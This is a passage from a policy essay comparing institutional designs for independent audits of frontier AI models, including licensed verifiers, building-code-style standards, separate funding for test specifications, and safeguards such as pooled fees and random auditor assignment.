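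Cato would instead create a separate private body for each kind of risk. The body for biological risks might answer to the Department of Health and Human Services, CAISI would set minimum requirements for all of them, and only the government could stop a release. This would put the pathogen trial under an agency with expertise in pathogens. However, several bodies would each want access to the same model before its release, and Cato acknowledges that developers might try to be overseen by the most lenient one.

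### Licensed auditors with their own tests

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea of independent verification organisations (IVOs) with colleagues at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes AI assurance. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield argues that Congress should license private verifiers instead of just giving CAISI more money. The tests don't exist yet, she writes, and somebody will have to rebuild them as models improve. The best independent evaluators are small and depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A guaranteed market would attract investment and talent.

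King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, defends the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds. King argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be wrong, whereas licensed verifiers can update their methods. King expects competition to keep the verifiers good, because no developer wants one that has a reputation for slowness or incompetence, or that charges more than its rivals.

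This argument does not fully support King's conclusion. Speed, competence and price matter to the developer, but the public also needs the verifier to be strict, and a developer may prefer one that isn't. Two honest verifiers could disagree about the pathogen rule because they recruited different people. One that recruited people with no scientific training might find 15% success without the model and 36% with it, so the model would fail. Another that recruited biology students might find 40% and 60%, which is only one and a half times as high, so the model would pass. The developer could then hire the second verifier without asking anyone to cheat.

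King replies that the Commerce Department can revoke the licence of a verifier that does biased or shoddy work. That deters bad work only if somebody detects it, and catastrophes are too rare to expose a lenient verifier. It would be better for the government to specify who counts as a novice. Hadfield was defending the June draft of the bill, which would have let CAISI decide what level of risk was acceptable. The July bill is less clear about who would set that level.

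Fathom acknowledges that independent evaluation still lacks much of what it needs. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs an AI auditing firm, says clients can't tell which evaluators are competent. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs another evaluation company, says that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" at present. Fathom sees these problems as a reason to build a profession, with rules on independence, shared standards of practice, accreditation and clear liability. Financial auditing acquired most of these safeguards over decades, often after a scandal. A law that required IVOs within 18 months would have to create many of them while already relying on them.

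Liability is especially unsettled. Fathom notes that nobody knows who would pay if a system passed an evaluation and then caused harm, and that this uncertainty may keep evaluators out of the market. The FRONTIER Act would solve the problem for evaluators by protecting them from most lawsuits. In the invented case, the January auditor could lose its licence but would probably owe the victims nothing.

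The law may also define the audit too narrowly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have done little to change employers' behaviour. An auditor who tests only whether a model answers written questions about pathogens could pass the model without finding out whether it helps someone in a laboratory.

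### The building-code pattern

None of the main AI proposals copies the building-code system in full. If Congress did copy it, an open standards body would draft the pathogen trial, including the task, the participants and how much effort testers put into questioning the model. Congress or an agency would choose the limit and adopt a specific edition of the trial, such as the 2027 edition. An auditor who had no part in writing the trial would run it, and a public official would approve or refuse the release.

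Cato's constitutional argument supports this arrangement better than it supports a single industry body. Private experts write the standards and run the tests, while public officials make the standards binding and decide whether to stop a model. The standards body also can't change the law by publishing a new edition of its standards.

King's warning about fixed standards is the best argument against this arrangement. The January trial would still be the legal test in April, even though everyone knew of a better one. Building codes have a clause for new methods that lets an official accept an equivalent, but the applicant has to ask. Builders ask because the new product is cheaper or better, but a developer whose model passes the old trial has no reason to propose a harder one. An AI version of the clause would therefore have to let the auditor or the agency require a newer test, with some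 limit on how often.

It would also be hard to find enough qualified voters. Thousands of building officials can vote on ICC codes, and most have spent years enforcing them. Far fewer public employees know how to test a frontier model. CAISI, the national laboratories and public-health agencies could supply some, but the electorate would still be small, which would make it easier to lobby, and many of its members could earn much more by joining a developer.

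### Keeping industry money out of the specifications

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy divide the work by who pays for it. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. AI companies could not fund any *specification*, the text that defines what "safe" and "tested" mean. They would instead fund *infrastructure*, the testing tools that all evaluators share, perhaps through MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND, would carry out the evaluations.

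For the pathogen rule, independently funded writers would decide that a doubling is too much. Engineers paid by the developers would maintain the software that records and scores the trial, and RAND or a similar institution would run the trial. A small group with security clearances could tell the test designers what real attackers are trying to do, without writing the test. The public would see a rating, the developer would see the confidential findings, and only officials with clearance would see details that could help an attacker.

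This plan addresses a conflict of interest that Thomas's board leaves in place. Nguyen and colleagues compare the conflict to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. They also worry that a board's public members may come to favor other interests over time, even if they outnumber industry members.

But whoever pays for the tools can also influence the result. If the shared software allows a model three attempts at each question by default, it will measure less ability than software that allows ten. The specification would need to fix such settings, or independent engineers would need to be able to inspect and change them. Nguyen and colleagues want common tools because results from different evaluators are otherwise hard to compare. That is a good reason to accept some industry money for the tools, as long as the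 funders don't choose the settings.

They would also put each company's money and access to its models in one multi-year agreement, so that no company could quietly withdraw either. That is better than negotiating access before every release. But they don't say where the neutral money for specifications would come from, or who could halt a model that failed. Their plan covers writing and auditing much more fully than adopting. A legislature could fill that gap by adopting the specifications as it would a building code.

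They are more cautious than most advocates about what a test can prove. They recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model on one date soon loses its value. In the invented case, the January certificate would certify that the developer keeps looking for better ways to question its model. The developer might then have found the problem before April.

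### Four failures from building regulation

A supervised industry body would be exposed to bloc voting even with an independent majority. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. If the ten voted together, they would need two public governors to pass a rule, and only one to block it with a tie. Thomas would have developers elect their governors jointly, so that no company owned a seat. But new independent governors would need majority support from both groups, so on a board split like FINRA's, five industry governors could keep out a candidate they considered too strict. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, and this method would produce them, but they would be somewhat less independent.

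The building-code pattern has the same weakness, as the home builders' four reserved seats at the ICC showed. An agency has no seats to fill, so developers would focus on influencing its leaders and Congress. Licensed auditors don't vote either, but each developer in effect chooses its test when it chooses an auditor. Separate funding removes one source of influence over the specification, though the people writing it could still have friends, former colleagues or future employers at the developers.

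*Stale adoption.* Licensed auditors could probably respond to the April discovery fastest, if their approved plans allowed for updates. An industry body would have to wait for its supervisor, and an agency would have to wait for public comment. The building-code pattern would be slowest, because the standards body would have to publish a new edition before the government could adopt it. All of them could respond faster if the law fixed only the limit and left the method to specialists.

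All five designs could overload inspectors because they would need the same few experts. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, which at Thomas's figure of $1 million each would pay for 100 engineers and nothing else. An industry levy could raise more, and a market for auditors might train new people, though not by the first deadline. Nguyen and colleagues suggest offering scholarships in return for public service and borrowing engineers from developers to build the shared tools. They would add conflict-of-interest rules so that people don't use evaluation work as a route to a job at a developer.

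*Client-chosen inspectors.* The United States is about to try this in AI. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies in the September accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence means. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from accreditation rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

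A developer can't replace government testers or the staff of an industry body, so they don't have to please it to keep their work. In its letter to the Senate, the coalition demands independent audits but doesn't say who would choose the auditor, so a law based on the letter could still let developers choose their own. Among building inspectors, those who work for a city don't need the builder's business, but Florida also lets owners hire private ones.

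### Safeguards, and the evidence for them

A legislature could add most of the following safeguards to any of the five designs. The evidence for them varies widely, and none of it comes from trials with AI auditors.

| Safeguard | Best support | Main weakness of that support |
|---|---|---|
| Published votes and seat agreements | The ICC's unpublished agreement with the home builders | A single case, with no comparison |
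| Cap on industry seats | Voting arithmetic and the stalled energy code | Other causes may explain much of the stall |
| Final vote by people with no financial stake | The 2019 energy vote, which reversed committee decisions | Shows different results, not better ones |
| Random assignment, pooled fixed fees and re-checks together | The Gujarat experiment | Tested on factories, and only as a package |
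| Pooled fees alone | Analogy with financial auditing and German boiler inspection | No test of the effect |
| Public grading of auditors | Analogy with insurers' grades of building departments | Better grades go with lower losses, but nobody has tested publication |

Publishing votes has a serious drawback, because a lobby that can see how each member voted can reward friends and punish opponents. The ICC's officials are numerous and mostly obscure, so secrecy gives them some protection. It would protect an AI committee of 15 well-known experts less, because developers would probably learn how they voted anyway. Publishing seat agreements has no comparable drawback.

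A cap on industry seats needs a matching voting rule, because a third of the seats is nearly enough to block a text that needs two-thirds support. A final vote by people with no financial stake would add another check, but they would need time and staff to study the pathogen trial. Otherwise they might follow the first voting guide they received.

Garcia and Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes combining several safeguards in a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. The proposal is partly a response to recent Supreme Court decisions that weakened the independence of federal agencies. Garcia and Siegel Singh conclude that Congress should still give government a useful role in overseeing private auditors. Their case rests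 on analogies with car crash tests, drug approval and company accounts, though the Gujarat results support part of it.

Voluntary membership is the weak point, because the developer with the most to hide can stay out. The clearinghouse could start with volunteers, so that no one is forced to pay, and Congress could later make membership a condition of release. An official who picks auditors by judgment could also undermine the clearinghouse's neutrality by sending a hostile auditor to a company the administration dislikes. The Gujarat researchers assigned auditors by random draw, which outsiders can verify. A draw for a pathogen trial would have to be limited to auditors who know biology, and if only one or two qualify, the draw would do little to prevent a biased assignment.

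Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a simpler version. Each leading company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. In support, they cite Enron, whose auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. The case shows why it is dangerous for an auditor to depend on a client, but not that a pooled fund would solve the problem.

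A fund also can't do much if the developer still controls the scope of the assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes an industry practice in which developers bring in outside assessors when, and in as much depth as, they consider most useful. An assessor with secure funding could still be brought in too late, or be given only the version of a model that refuses dangerous questions.

AI audits are easier to re-check than roof ties, since a second team can rerun many tests from saved records and the same version of the model. A human trial costs more to repeat, but the team could still rescore the participants' work. Because there are few developers, a public body would have to re-check a large share of audits. Suppose an auditor does four audits a year and falsifies all of them. If the body re-checks one audit in ten at random, it has about a 34% chance of selecting at least one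 of the four. If it re-checks half, the chance is about 94%.

Those re-checks could also provide the grades. The public would learn more from a grade based on how often an auditor's results hold up than from one based on staff numbers and certificates. But if grades showed which auditors were strict, developers who could choose their own auditors could avoid the strict ones, much as New York drivers tended to leave garages that failed their cars. Public grades are therefore safer where someone other than the developer assigns the auditor.
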